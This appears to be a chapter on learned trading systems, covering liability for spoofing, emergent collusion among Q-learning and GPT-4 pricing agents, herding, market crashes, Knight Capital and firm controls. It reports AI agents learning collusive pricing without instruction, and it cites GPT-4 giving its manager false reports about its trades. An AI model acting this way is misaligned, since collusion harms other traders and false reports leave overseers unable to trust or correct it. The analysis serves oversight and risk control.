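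Strict liability would hold a firm responsible for any manipulation by its system, even if the firm took every reasonable precaution. This would give firms the strongest reason to test their policies. In *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation*, Bathaee (2018) objects that it could discourage innovation and keep smaller firms out. He prefers a sliding scale on which courts relax the requirement of intent when a system is opaque or runs without supervision, and apply the usual tests when people supervise it closely. This rewards supervision, but courts would have to decide how much is enough for a system that sends thousands of orders a second.

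Jonathan Hall puts the responsibility on the managers who choose to use a complex model. He suggests training trading systems on the regulatory rule book and repeating the training so that they don't forget it. He would also test whether a system still complies when it could break a rule without being caught. The idea of training on the rule book comes from a method for language models, which can read a rule and criticise their own answers. A policy that receives only prices and order sizes can't read a rule book, so somebody would have to translate each rule into a reward or a constraint. For spoofing, this would require a definition of intent that a computer can apply.

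*Definitions of Intent Suitable for Algorithms* (Ashton, 2022) proposes definitions of intent that can be applied to algorithms. The general idea is to infer an algorithm's purpose from how it chooses its actions, without assuming that it has a mind. For example, an investigator could test a trading policy in a simulator where other traders cannot see its large buy orders. If the policy then stops placing them, their purpose was probably to influence those traders, because an honest buyer would still have a reason to place them.

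Such a test could give courts better evidence than the builder's word, but it requires the exact version of the policy that made the trades and a simulator whose traders react realistically. A change in behaviour would not prove deception, because a legitimate policy may also display orders to attract sellers.

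## Several learned traders in one market: collusion and herding

Traders can also profit at others' expense without misleading anyone. If the few traders who know what a share is worth all trade less than they would if they competed, the price moves against them more slowly and each earns more. People would normally have to agree to do this, and a secret agreement leaves evidence. In simulated markets, trading programs have learned to do this without communicating. Learned traders can also cause harm by acting alike even when none of them profits, for example by all selling into a falling market.

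### Why holding back pays

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, extend a standard model of informed trading that Albert Kyle published in 1985. Each round of their market works as follows:

1. An asset takes a new value v, which only a few informed speculators know.
2. Each speculator sends an order without seeing the others' orders. Noise traders, who know nothing about the value, send random orders.
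3. A market maker sees only the total of all these orders, y, and sets one price p for everyone. The market maker wants to hold little inventory and to keep the price close to the true value.
4. Another group of investors sells when the price is above its usual level v̄ and buys when it is below.
5. A speculator who bought x shares earns (v − p) × x.

The resulting price is

p = v̄ + λy

where λ is how far each extra share ordered moves the price. Suppose two speculators, A and B, know that the share is worth 1.20 dollars more than usual, and λ is a tenth of a cent.

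| | A's order | B's order | Price rise | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| They compete | 400 | 400 | $0.80 | $160 | $160 |
| Both hold back | 300 | 300 | $0.60 | $180 | $180 |
| A breaks ranks | 450 | 300 | $0.75 | $202.50 | $135 |

When each buys 400 shares, neither trader can gain by changing only their own order. When each buys 300, both earn more, but either could earn still more by buying 450 while the other stays at 300. The extra profit they make when both buy 300 comes from the people on the other side of the trades. The price also becomes less informative, reflecting half of the good news instead of two thirds.

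Holding back can last only if a trader who stops doing so loses money as a result. Suppose B responds to A's larger order by going back to 400 shares for two rounds. A gained 22.50 dollars from the larger order but then loses 20 dollars a round compared with continued restraint. With a discount factor of 0.95, the two rounds cost A 37 dollars, which is more than it gained, so a patient A would not have placed the larger order.

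### Punishment triggered by prices

Dou and colleagues replaced the speculators with programs that use Q-learning, one of the simplest forms of reinforcement learning. A Q-learning program keeps a table with one entry for every combination of a situation s and an order x. After each round, it updates the entry it has just used:

new Q(s, x) = (1 − η) × old Q(s, x) + η × (profit + ρ × best Q in the next situation)

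Here η is the learning rate and ρ is the discount factor. At first the program mostly chooses orders at random, and later it mostly chooses the order with the highest entry. The situation includes the previous round's price, so the program can react to what the others did. Nothing in the table refers to cooperation or punishment.

The programs nevertheless ended up with profits above the competitive level, in some markets by using price triggers. With a price trigger, a program holds back while prices look normal and trades aggressively after a price that suggests another trader did not hold back.

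The threat works only if B can tell from the price when A has ordered more. In the example, two restrained speculators order 600 shares in total, and A's larger order raises this to 750. Suppose B punishes whenever the total implied by the price exceeds 700. If the noise traders' orders have a standard deviation of 50 shares, B catches A 84% of the time and punishes wrongly in 2% of the rounds when A has held back. If the standard deviation is 500 shares, these rates become 54% and 42%, so the threat gives A almost no reason to hold back.

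According to the survey *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026), price-trigger collusion arises only when price efficiency and information asymmetry are not too high. Efficient prices hinder collusion because a good market maker reacts strongly to informed orders, so speculators have to hide their orders among those of noise traders. In Kyle's original model, which has a single informed trader, that trader's orders are on average exactly as large as the noise. Informed orders therefore shrink as the noise does, and a change in one speculator's behaviour stays hard to detect even when there is little noise.

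### Collusion by shared mistake

The programs also earned excess profits in noisy and efficient markets, where punishment cannot work. These profits came from a learning bias that all the programs shared, termed "artificial stupidity" in the survey.

In the market where noise orders have a standard deviation of 500 shares, if the rival buys 400 shares, buying 400 earns 160 dollars on average and buying 300 earns 150. But the noise moves the profit from round to round by about 200 dollars on the larger order and about 150 on the smaller one. With a learning rate of 0.01, the table entry for 400 shares still varies by about 14 dollars around its correct value. This exceeds the 10-dollar difference in average profit between the two orders, so the program will often rank them wrongly.

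The errors do not cancel out, because the program corrects only its overestimates. If good luck makes the entry for 400 shares too high, the program keeps buying 400 and later results correct the entry. But the program stops buying 400 if bad luck makes the entry too low, so it gets no later results to correct it. Larger orders have more volatile profits, so the program abandons them too early more often than small ones. When every program makes this mistake, each faces rivals that trade less aggressively, and all earn more than they would in competition.

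This kind of excess profit is fragile because a single trader with a better learning method would notice that larger orders are more profitable and would take most of the gain. Unlike price-trigger collusion, a shared bias provides no defence against such a trader.

In a 2025 discussion of the paper, Hao Yang matches the two outcomes to two equilibria from economic theory, price-trigger and experience-based. In the second, each trader does what looks best given its own incomplete experience.

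One could try to tell the two apart by forcing one program to change its behaviour and watching how the others respond. *Beyond Human Intervention* (2025), which studied programs that set prices for products, shows why this test needs care. After a forced price cut, the rival cut its own price too and then slowly raised it again, which looks like punishment followed by forgiveness. But the rival also cut its price after a forced price increase, even though keeping it steady should have won customers. The programs seem to have learned to react to any change without learning much about how the market works.

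### Would it happen in a real market?

Some of the criticism is about the word "collusion". Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that collusion means a secret agreement, while the Wharton paper itself says there was none. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) notes that prices above the competitive level are not the same as collusion, since a program can fail to compete for reasons unrelated to collusion. This is a good point about the shared bias, but it matters less for price triggers, where each program's restraint depends on the threat from the others. The choice of word does not change how much the people on the other side of the trades lose.

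The objections to the learning method are more serious. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) points out that most of this research uses Q-learning, although there is little evidence that firms widely use it to set prices. It also cites work in which enough random exploration made the collusion disappear, and other work in which the collusion broke down once the programs left their training environment. The last finding is particularly relevant to trading, because a trading policy normally trains in a simulator and then meets rivals that trained elsewhere.

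Training is also slow. Suppose the table covers 30 price levels, 10 asset values and 15 order sizes, or 4,500 entries. At a learning rate of 0.01, halving the error in one entry takes 69 updates, so halving the errors in the whole table takes at least 310,000 rounds. A program that trades once a day would need more than 1,200 years, while one that trades every second would need about 13 trading days. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) explains that random exploration, which takes up much of this time, cannot teach collusion, because a rival that acts at random offers no restraint to reward and no punishment to avoid. The paper also describes faster algorithms, which apply what they learn about one price to similar prices instead of learning about each one separately.

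During those 310,000 rounds, the simulated market's rules, noise level and rivals stay the same. Real markets change within months, and firms retrain or replace their models.

The gain from abandoning collusion also grows with the number of traders. If ten speculators instead of two limit their combined trading to the same 600 shares, each earns 36 dollars, but one who trades more while the others hold back earns 109. That triples the trader's profit, compared with an increase of an eighth when there are only two speculators. Large share markets have many informed traders, and excess profits attract more, so collusion is more plausible in a thinly traded coin or bond that only a handful of firms quote.

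Later tests weaken the objection about simple learners but do not remove it. *Algorithmic collusion* (2021), a review, reports that a deep Q-network, which uses a neural network instead of a table, learned to collude faster than ordinary Q-learning but reached lower profits. *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023) cites another deep Q-learning study with results close to the original ones. It also cites evidence that collusion arises because the learners update only the value of the action they just tried. A trading firm can partly avoid this by using recorded prices to estimate what a larger or smaller order would have earned.

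Lillo and Macrì (2024) ran the test closest to real trading. They trained two deep Q-learning programs to sell the same asset in a market where every sale lowers the price. Economic theory predicts that each will rush to sell ahead of the other. The programs instead came close to the selling schedule that was best for both together.

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had agents based on GPT-4 set prices for competing products. Without long training in the market, the agents quickly reached prices above the competitive level. Harmless-looking changes to the prompt's wording had a large effect on how high the prices went. The experiment had few sellers, and they could see each other's prices, which makes coordination much easier than in an anonymous order book.

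The closest evidence from a real market comes from German petrol stations. After stations began to adopt pricing software, margins rose gradually over about two years, roughly as long as human sellers take to establish collusion. The researchers had to infer from price patterns which stations had adopted the software, and could not see what kind of algorithm it used. No comparable evidence exists for a financial market, where changes in profit have many more possible causes.

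Even in simulations, the harm to other traders varies. *Market efficiency, informational asymmetry and pseudo-collusion of adaptively learning agents* (2024) found that when learning traders restricted their trading, prices became less accurate if information was cheap. If information was expensive, prices became more accurate because informed traders accumulated more capital and did a larger share of the trading.

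### How similar traders enlarge a fall

Herding occurs when many traders buy or sell the same assets at the same time because they react alike. It does not have to be profitable for anyone, and the traders do not have to know about each other.

Learned traders can become similar by training on the same price history, using the same commercial language model, or working under the same risk limits. In June 2026, Breeden of the Bank of England warned that agents might react identically to the same signal (Constantin, 2026, *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns*). The Bank's Financial Policy Committee (FPC) returned to the subject in November and examined what happens when many agents respond to similar information (Business Quarter, 2026, *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI*).

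Markets normally cope well with bad traders, because one trader's error tends to offset another's. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* notes that this argument assumes independent errors. If the errors of N traders have a correlation of c with one another, they average out only as well as those of

N / (1 + (N − 1) × c)

independent traders. With a correlation of 0.3, a hundred traders count for 3.3. Adding another thousand changes almost nothing.

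Similar orders become dangerous when falling prices force further sales. Suppose ten funds each hold 100 million dollars of the same asset, bought with 20 million of their own capital and 80 million of borrowed money. Each fund may hold at most five times its capital. Bad news lowers the price by 2%. Each holding is now worth 98 million and each fund's capital is 18 million, so each fund may hold only 90 million and must sell 8 million. Those sales lower the price further, which reduces capital again.

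As the table shows, selling 100 million dollars' worth lowers the price by 1% in the deep market and by 2.5% in the thin one.

| | Forced sales, deep market | Price fall | Forced sales, thin market | Price fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad news | – | 2.0% | – | 2.0% |
| First round | $80 million | 0.8% | $80 million | 2.0% |
| Second round | $29 million | 0.3% | $72 million | 1.8% |
| Third round | $10 million | 0.1% | $58 million | 1.5% |
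| All later rounds | $5 million | under 0.1% | $121 million | 3.0% |
| Total | $124 million | 3.2% | $331 million | 9.8% |

Every fund follows a sensible rule, and none could have seen the danger by backtesting on recorded prices, because its own sales don't change those prices. Variety among the funds makes the fall much smaller. If five of the ten had no such rule and kept their holdings, the total fall in the thin market would be 3.7% instead of 9.8%.

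A learned policy can behave like one of these funds without an explicit limit. If selling after a jump in volatility was profitable in training, the policy will do it again, and so will other policies trained on the same crashes. If a thousand accounts had used the volatility rule that Gort and colleagues gave their crypto agents, they would all have sold within minutes of each other.

### Jonathan Hall's warning

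Hall made the best-known version of the argument in his 2024 speech, which also contained the thought experiment about a policy that profits from unstable markets. He called neural networks that trade with considerable autonomy "deep trading agents", and worried that they could make markets brittle and highly correlated.

Neural networks are brittle because of how they learn. A network can perform well across its training data and then fail abruptly in a situation outside it. If only one firm's network fails this way, the problem is confined to that firm. But firms that use similar methods on similar data will tend to have networks that fail in the same situations, and these correlated failures affect the whole market. Each firm could therefore test its own agent and correctly find it safe while the market as a whole remained exposed.

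Experiments give some support for shared failure, since the false prices that Nehemya and colleagues designed for one network also misled others. But those networks shared their data preparation code, whereas competing firms work to find data and methods that others lack. Hall's argument depends on how similar the agents at different firms are, and outsiders have little evidence about that.

Hall also said such agents could collude in ways that are hard to detect. But in October 2025 he told a parliamentary committee that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at that time, according to Commons, in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*. He named herding as something to monitor, along with closer links between important markets such as the British government bond market.

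Hall returned to the subject on 11 November 2026 at a workshop on quantitative finance, in a speech that the Bank of England's *Speeches* lists as *Principals and Agents*. Jakubowski reported Hall's warning that autonomous agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the provision of liquidity, which is the supply of traders willing to take the other side of an order. The two markets in the table differ only in liquidity, and the thin one fell three times as far after the same news. It is prudent for each learned market maker to withdraw its quotes when conditions look unfamiliar, but if they all do so, they can turn a deep market into a thin one just as forced sales begin.

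### Testing for herding

A central bank needs to know how language-model agents behave before a crash happens. In April 2026, Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* reported that the Bank was running scenario analyses and simulations, with herding as a main subject. The Bank was responding to lawmakers who had accused it of a "wait-and-see" approach.

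The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which is owned by central banks, launched *Project Logos* (2026) on 4 June and is running it with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. Language-model agents act as portfolio managers in a simulated market, and the researchers compare them with agents that follow simple fixed rules. BIS plans to study what makes the agents' behaviour correlated, examine whether they amplify shocks under stress, and test interventions that might change this behaviour.

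The comparison with rule-based agents is the most useful part of the design. Traders of all kinds tend to sell on bad news, so a comparison is needed to show whether language models sell more uniformly than the news justifies. BIS described the project as ongoing at its launch and has planned a proof-of-concept report, so the project does not yet provide evidence for or against herding. The simulation uses portfolio managers, not market makers, so it may reveal little about vanishing liquidity. Agents may also recognise a simulated crisis from their training text, and the models tested will be older than those in use by the time the report is published.

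Other experiments give reason to doubt that herding is inevitable. Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, adapted a laboratory experiment in which each participant receives a private hint about an asset's value and sees what earlier participants did. Language models relied on their own hints more than people do and followed the crowd less. But when explicitly instructed to maximise profit, they could be led to herd when following others was rational.

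In *Can Large Language Models Trade?* (2025), Lopez-Lira built a simulated share market whose agents were told to act as value investors, momentum traders or market makers. The agents kept to these roles. Their differences came from the prompts, which implies that thousands of customers who give the same app the same instruction, such as "make me money", could end up with very similar traders.

The real-world evidence is also mixed. The returns of AI-driven hedge funds were less correlated with one another than those of other funds, and the six models in Alpha Arena got very different results trading the same coins. But all three models in Wang and Saxena's later test sold their whole position after one fake headline. These findings are compatible, because traders can differ on ordinary days, when the information is ambiguous, and still agree completely when the news is dramatic. Average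 correlations mostly measure ordinary days, so they are weak evidence of how traders would behave in a crash.

### The flash crash of May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by several per cent within minutes and recovered most of the loss almost as quickly. Two regulators, the CFTC and the SEC, reconstructed the events in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*.

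Investors were already nervous about Greek debt. At 2:32 p.m., a fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts (S&P 500 futures) worth about $4.1 billion. It used a program that sold at a rate equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price.

The rule was based on the assumption that high volume means many willing buyers. High-frequency traders bought some of the contracts at first, then began selling them, largely to one another. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts among themselves and with others, while their combined holdings grew by only about 200. These trades all counted as volume. If volume rises from 10,000 to 40,000 contracts a minute because the same contracts change hands repeatedly, a 9% rule increases sales from 900 to 3,600 a minute even though no new buyer has appeared.

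The E-mini fell by about 5% in less than five minutes. Offers to buy it shrank to less than 1% of that morning's level. At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the exchange paused trading for five seconds, after which buyers returned and the price began to recover. Meanwhile, many automated traders in individual shares had stopped because their data looked abnormal, and some shares traded at a cent or at 100,000 dollars.

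The episode shows both halves of the mechanism, a seller whose rate increased as the market deteriorated and buyers who withdrew together. But the selling program followed a formula that a person had written and anyone could have read, rather than one it had learned. The regulators classified the high-frequency firms by how they traded, and their account does not depend on whether any of them had fitted their models to data. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017) later found that the most active high-frequency traders did not change their trading pattern as prices fell, so they probably did not start the crash, even if they did nothing to stop it.

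A learned execution policy might have slowed down when prices fell, if its training data included similar falls. But if it had trained on ordinary days, when high volume does mean many buyers, it could have learned the 9% rule by itself, and nobody could have found the rule by reading the code.

### The crypto liquidations of October 2025

The crypto market went through a larger forced sale on 10 October 2025. After US stock markets had closed that Friday, President Trump announced an additional 100% tariff on Chinese goods. Bitcoin, which had traded at about 122,000 dollars that day, fell below 105,000, and many smaller coins lost more than half their value within minutes before partly recovering. The data company CoinGlass counted more than 19 billion dollars of liquidated positions, held by about 1.6 million traders, in 24 hours. That figure is the size of the positions, not the loss;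 at tenfold leverage, the margin behind them would have been about 1.9 billion dollars.

The loop resembles the one with the ten funds, except that the venue does the selling. Each round of liquidations pushes the price down to the level at which the next accounts run out of margin. Traders who bought at similar prices with similar leverage have similar liquidation prices, even if they have nothing else in common.

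Binance's margin rules made matters worse. Traders could use USDe, a token designed to be worth one dollar, as margin, and Binance valued it at the price on its own exchange. That price fell to about 65 cents while USDe stayed close to a dollar elsewhere. An account with 10,000 USDe as margin then had about 6,500 dollars behind its positions, and could face liquidation even if those positions had barely lost money. Binance later paid about 283 million dollars in compensation to users affected by this and similar price gaps.

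Some venues also ran short of money to cover bankrupt accounts and used auto-deleveraging, which closes profitable positions on the other side of the market. Suppose a trader owns 100 coins and has sold 100 perpetual futures short to cancel out the price risk. The price falls from 100 to 80 dollars, and the venue closes the short position at 80. The trader's gain of 2,000 dollars on the short position offsets the loss on the coins so far, but the coins are now unprotected. If the price then drops to 70, the trader loses 1,000 dollars, so the trader may sell the coins at once and add to the fall.

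Liquidation and auto-deleveraging follow fixed rules and would have worked the same way if people had placed every order by hand. Learned systems may have contributed to the fall by choosing high leverage beforehand or by withdrawing quotes during it, and some may have helped to end it by buying. Public liquidation totals cannot distinguish between these possibilities, because they do not identify the accounts or the software behind them. The venues have the account records, but these show only orders. To establish what a learned policy contributed, an investigator would also need to obtain the version that was running that evening and replay its decisions.

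## Limits, monitoring and human oversight inside a firm

On 1 August 2012, the American broker Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders in 45 minutes and lost more than 460 million dollars. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), traces the loss to a software update that reached only seven of eight servers. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying the findings.

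### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight's order router split each customer's "parent" order into smaller "child" orders and sent them to exchanges. The firm had stopped using one of the router's functions, Power Peg, in 2003 but left the code in place. Power Peg used a running count of executed shares to detect when a parent order was full. In 2005, Knight moved that count to another part of the program without retesting Power Peg.

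In July 2012, Knight wrote new code for a retail trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange. The code reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician did not copy the new code to one of the eight servers, and Knight did not require a second person to check. When the programme opened on 1 August, orders with that setting started Power Peg on that server. Power Peg no longer had a working count of filled shares, so it kept sending child orders after the parent orders were full. The 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks.

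Knight had a warning before the market opened at 9:30 a.m. From about 8:01, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

After the market opened, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account for trades that the software could not match to customer orders. The account had a $2 million limit, but nothing connected the limit to the router. If the position grew at an even pace, it passed the limit within the first second. The monitoring screen raised no alarms, did not display the limits and fell behind when volume was high.

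Staff then tried to repair the router while it was still trading. In one attempt they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which started Power Peg on those servers too. When the orders stopped, Knight had net purchases of about 3.5 billion dollars in 80 stocks and net short sales of 3.15 billion in 74 others.

The SEC's findings suggest several cheap controls that would have prevented or limited the loss. Knight could have had a second person check the update, compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it, and blocked new orders once its total position passed a set amount. The firm also had no written instructions on when to disconnect a faulty system. Its price limit did not apply to these 212 orders, and would not have blocked excess orders at normal prices anyway.

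Ten months earlier, another Knight program had quoted prices from leftover test data and lost nearly 7.5 million dollars. Knight fixed that program but did not ask whether its other systems could send erroneous orders. It later agreed to pay 12 million dollars to settle the charges over the August losses, according to the SEC (2013).

Knight's router was ordinary software that had learned nothing from data, and a programmer could have found the fault by reading the code. The controls Knight lacked also apply to learned trading systems, because they act on orders regardless of how a program chose them. A learned policy needs such controls even more, since reading its code does not reveal what it will do. Its errors may also be harder to catch, because a bad forecast can lead to orders that look normal.

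### One faulty order

A pre-trade limit is a fixed check outside the model that blocks an order before it reaches the market. Firms use several because each catches different faults.

The million-dollar fund in the earlier example holds 100 shares, priced at about 50 dollars each, and its model's target is 400. If the system buys 300 shares but the confirmation never reaches the model, the model's input still shows 100 shares, so it orders another 300 one second later and every second after that. The settings in the table are examples.

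| Check | Setting | Effect on the repeated order |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed instruments | 500 large American shares | None, the share is on the list |
| Price limit | Within 2% of the last trade | None, the price is normal |
| Order size | At most $25,000 | None, each order is about $15,000 |
| Stale data | Prices at most 2 seconds old | None, the price feed works |
| Rate limit | 20 orders a minute | Delays the 21st order |
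| Leverage cap | Holdings no larger than the fund | Blocks the 67th order |
| Independent position count | At most 1,000 of these shares | Blocks the 4th order |

Four of the checks let every copy of the order through, because each copy is reasonable on its own. The position count works because it uses the broker's record of trades instead of the model's. The fund still ends up with 600 shares too many, and selling them costs about $24 in spread plus commission. With no limit on the total, the system would order $9 million of shares in ten minutes.

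The count should include orders that are still waiting to fill. Otherwise, if confirmations take five seconds, several more orders get through before the count is updated. Some of Knight's trading groups had position limits with this gap. A rate limit also needs a follow-up action, because on its own it would only slow the purchases, and the fund would reach its leverage cap in the fourth minute.

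A kill switch cancels the system's waiting orders and stops it from sending new ones. In this example, the switch should go off when the position count blocks an order, because the model would otherwise keep submitting orders. The switch needs its own connection to the broker, since a frozen program can't cancel its own orders.

The other checks catch different faults. A price limit stops an order entered at $500.20 instead of $50.02. A stale-data check stops trading when the feed freezes at $50 while the market falls to $45.

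These checks need some changes for crypto. Anyone can issue a token with the same name as a well-known one, so the list of allowed instruments should identify tokens by their contract address. Checks before signing are more important because a kill switch can't reverse a confirmed blockchain transaction. If the venue lets users restrict what an account key can do, the key should not have permission to withdraw funds.

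### Why the controls sit outside the model

Limits are more reliable in a check outside the model than in the reward function or an agent's prompt. A policy trained with a penalty for breaching a limit may still breach it when the expected profit is larger than the penalty, and a language model may misread an instruction or follow a false one. An external check applies the same rule regardless of what the model has learned, and it is simple enough to test completely. A position limit needs a few lines of code, and a tester can try values just below, at and just above it.

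Zhu and Cai separate a trading system into four functions: information, decision, execution and assurance. In the fund's case, information means collecting prices and holdings and recording when each arrived. The decision is the model's target holding. Execution turns that target into orders and is the only function that needs credentials to trade. Assurance includes the limits, the independent count, the logs and the kill switch.

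The repeated purchases began with an information fault, the lost confirmation. The model's decision would have been correct for a fund with 100 shares, and execution carried it out correctly. Only assurance could stop the purchases, because it had a separate source for the holdings. If its position count had relied on the same lost confirmation, it would have approved every order. Assurance therefore needs independent data as well as an independent program.

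These limits can't identify a bad trade of normal size. A model that loses 0.1% on every purchase can stay within all of them for months. The limits can also block a good trade. During a crash, when a firm most needs to sell or hedge, it may reach a daily order cap that suits a calm market. Firms therefore need a way to raise limits quickly, but the person who wants the trade shouldn't be able to raise them alone.

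### Releasing a system in stages

A firm can find many faults cheaply before a system trades real money. The sequence below starts with the system placing no orders and increases the amount at risk in stages. The criteria are examples, and a firm should write down its own before each stage begins.

| Stage | What happens | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen test | The builder fixes every setting and runs the system once on unused data | Profit after costs, with no breach of a limit |
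| Shadow running | The system receives live data and the firm records its decisions | Live inputs match those in the backtest, and decisions arrive on time |
| Paper orders | Orders go to a simulated venue | The limits block every faulty order that testers insert, and all position counts agree |
| Small capital | Real orders at the smallest useful size | Costs match the forecast, and staff can explain every position |
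| Larger capital | The firm doubles the size, then checks again | Market impact stays within the forecast at each size |

In Zhu and Cai's classification of evidence, a shadow portfolio is less prone to hindsight bias but does not test real fills or operational losses, so the last two stages use real orders.

A firm can check some criteria with little data. Suppose it expects an average cost of 0.10% per order, and the costs of individual orders have a standard deviation of 0.20%. If the actual average is 0.15%, the firm needs (2 × 0.20 / 0.05)² = 64 orders for the difference of 0.05 percentage points to equal two standard errors.

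Rare faults need far more. If a system has sent n orders without a fault, the highest fault rate still consistent with that record at the 95% level is about

3 / n

because (1 − 3/n)ⁿ is close to 5%. After 10,000 clean orders, the rate could still be 3 in 10,000. A system that sends 5,000 orders a day could then have a fault more than once a day. The formula also assumes that later orders resemble the earlier ones, which they may not in a crash. Testers should therefore insert faults on purpose instead of waiting for them.

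Releasing an update in stages is useful only if the stages test the part that might fail. Knight also released its update in stages, placing it on a few servers at a time from 27 July. But the retail programme opened only on 1 August, so the earlier stages probably didn't test how the new code would handle those orders.

The firm also needs to decide in advance when to go back a stage. An unexplained position should be enough reason to do so, but a week of losses usually should not, because it is weak evidence of a problem. Going back to the previous version is safe only if that version still works with the current data, rules and settings. Knight's did not, and restoring it spread the fault from one server to all eight.

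### What to watch besides profit

It can take years to tell from profits that a strategy has stopped working, so a firm also needs measurements that detect problems sooner. The most useful is often the difference between two records that should agree. For example, a program can compare the holdings in the model's input with the broker's records every few seconds. Any difference that lasts longer than a normal confirmation delay is an error, whether or not the fund is making money.

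Knight could have detected the problem without understanding Power Peg by comparing the shares it traded with the shares its customers had ordered. If the 212 orders had averaged 1,000 shares each, they would have totaled 212,000 shares, but Knight traded more than 397 million.

Other measurements are harder to interpret. Turnover may double because the model is malfunctioning or because there is important news. More cancelled orders may mean that prices are moving quickly, or that a policy has begun to place orders that are not meant to be filled. The firm should also track rejected orders, the age of the data behind each decision, the gap between expected and actual prices, and how often the system reaches a limit. It should investigate unusually large profits too, since they can come from a position the firm did not mean to hold.

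A language-model agent can change even when its owner has changed nothing, because another company may update the model behind it. The owner can rerun 200 stored cases every morning and compare the answers with earlier ones. If 2% normally differ by chance and one morning 15% do, the agent should stop trading until somebody finds out why.

A firm also needs to send each alarm to someone who knows what to do. Knight's emails went to a group in which nobody was responsible for acting on them. A firm could sensibly let software stop trading for faults with no harmless explanation, such as a mismatch in holdings, and send ambiguous signals to a named person.

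### Approval, supervision and review

A firm can have a person approve each trade, supervise the system as it trades, or review its trades afterwards. All three can be called human oversight, but they catch different errors.

Approving each trade gives the person the most power, but only works for slow trading. A reviewer who spends 30 seconds on each order can handle 780 in a trading day of six and a half hours, without a break. That is enough for a fund that makes ten large trades a week, but not for a market maker that changes thousands of quotes a minute. Approving only large orders saves time, but would have missed the repeated purchases because each one was small. The approval screen should therefore show the total position after the trade as well as the order itself.

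A supervisor lets the system trade and intervenes when something looks wrong. Time is the limiting factor, because the supervisor has to notice the problem, understand it, decide to act and then stop the orders. The table gives a rough estimate of what each delay costs, based on the Knight figures and assuming that the position grew evenly and that every part of it lost the same 6.9%.

| Orders stop after | Purchases plus short sales | Loss |
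|---|---|---|
| 1 second | $2.5 million | $0.2 million |
| 1 minute | $148 million | $10 million |
| 5 minutes | $739 million | $51 million |
| 45 minutes | $6.65 billion | $460 million |

The losses in the first three rows are probably overestimated, since a smaller position costs less to exit. Even so, a very good supervisor who needed one minute to act would have been about sixty times slower than an automatic limit that acted within a second. A supervisor is more useful against problems that develop over hours, such as a policy that gradually builds up a bet on one industry.

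Reviewing trades afterwards can reveal patterns that no single order shows, though it comes too late to prevent a loss. A reviewer with a month of trades may notice that an agent always buys after a certain website publishes a story. The reviewer needs a record of the inputs, the model version, the orders, the limits in force and any human approval. Zhu and Cai warn that even a profitable system may be unacceptable to operate if nobody can reconstruct the source, the model version or who authorised a trade.

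### Whether people notice the errors

People pay less attention when a machine is usually right. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had students monitor a simulated flight. Students without an automated aid responded correctly to 97% of the events that a generally reliable aid failed to report to other students. Those with the aid responded correctly to only 59%, although both groups' instruments showed the same information.

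People can become worse at supervising an AI system when the system is better. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua (2022) gave 181 professional recruiters AI recommendations of different quality. Those with the better AI put in less effort and judged applications less accurately than those with the weaker one. The experiment did not involve trading, but people who approve orders also check output that is usually right. If one order in a thousand is faulty, a reviewer who checks 780 a day will correctly approve every order on many days.

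Evidence is mixed on whether explanations help people catch a model's mistakes. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) asked people to estimate apartment prices with help from a model. Participants who could see how the model calculated its price were worse at correcting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal and colleagues (2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's answer whether it was right or wrong.

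*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2023) reports a more encouraging result from experiments with mazes. Explanations helped when they made checking the answer much easier than solving the maze. This probably explains much of the disagreement. A reviewer can check "revenue rose 12%, see page 4 of the filing" in a few seconds, but can't check a claim as vague as "momentum looks strong".

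An agent's explanation for a trade may be checkable and still not be the real reason for it. In Apollo Research's experiment, GPT-4 gave its manager false reports about why it had traded. Reviewers therefore also need to see the information the agent received, including its messages.

A firm can measure how well its reviewers catch errors by planting faulty orders that a later check will always block. Airport security tests screeners in a similar way, by occasionally adding the image of a weapon to the scan of a harmless bag. If reviewers catch 12 of 20 planted orders, the firm knows that they miss many errors of that kind. Planting orders regularly also gives reviewers a reason to stay alert.

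### When stopping is dangerous

Stopping a system leaves its existing positions open. Knight still held billions of dollars in unwanted stock after the router stopped, and its final loss depended on the price at which it could sell that stock.

An interruption can also leave a position incomplete. Suppose a fund wants to own 10 million dollars of one company's shares without exposure to the wider market. It buys the shares and plans to sell 10 million dollars of index futures, but the kill switch stops trading before it can. If the market falls 3% overnight and the shares fall with it, the fund loses 300,000 dollars that the futures would have covered. Selling all the shares at once would cost about 63,000 dollars in market impact if they trade like the share in the square-root example. The best response is probably for a trader to sell the futures by hand, which requires someone who is awake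 and has access.

A kill switch that cancels every order can also cancel protective ones, such as an order to sell if the price drops below a set level. In crypto, the switch may also stop the program that adds margin to a leveraged position, and the venue may then liquidate the position.

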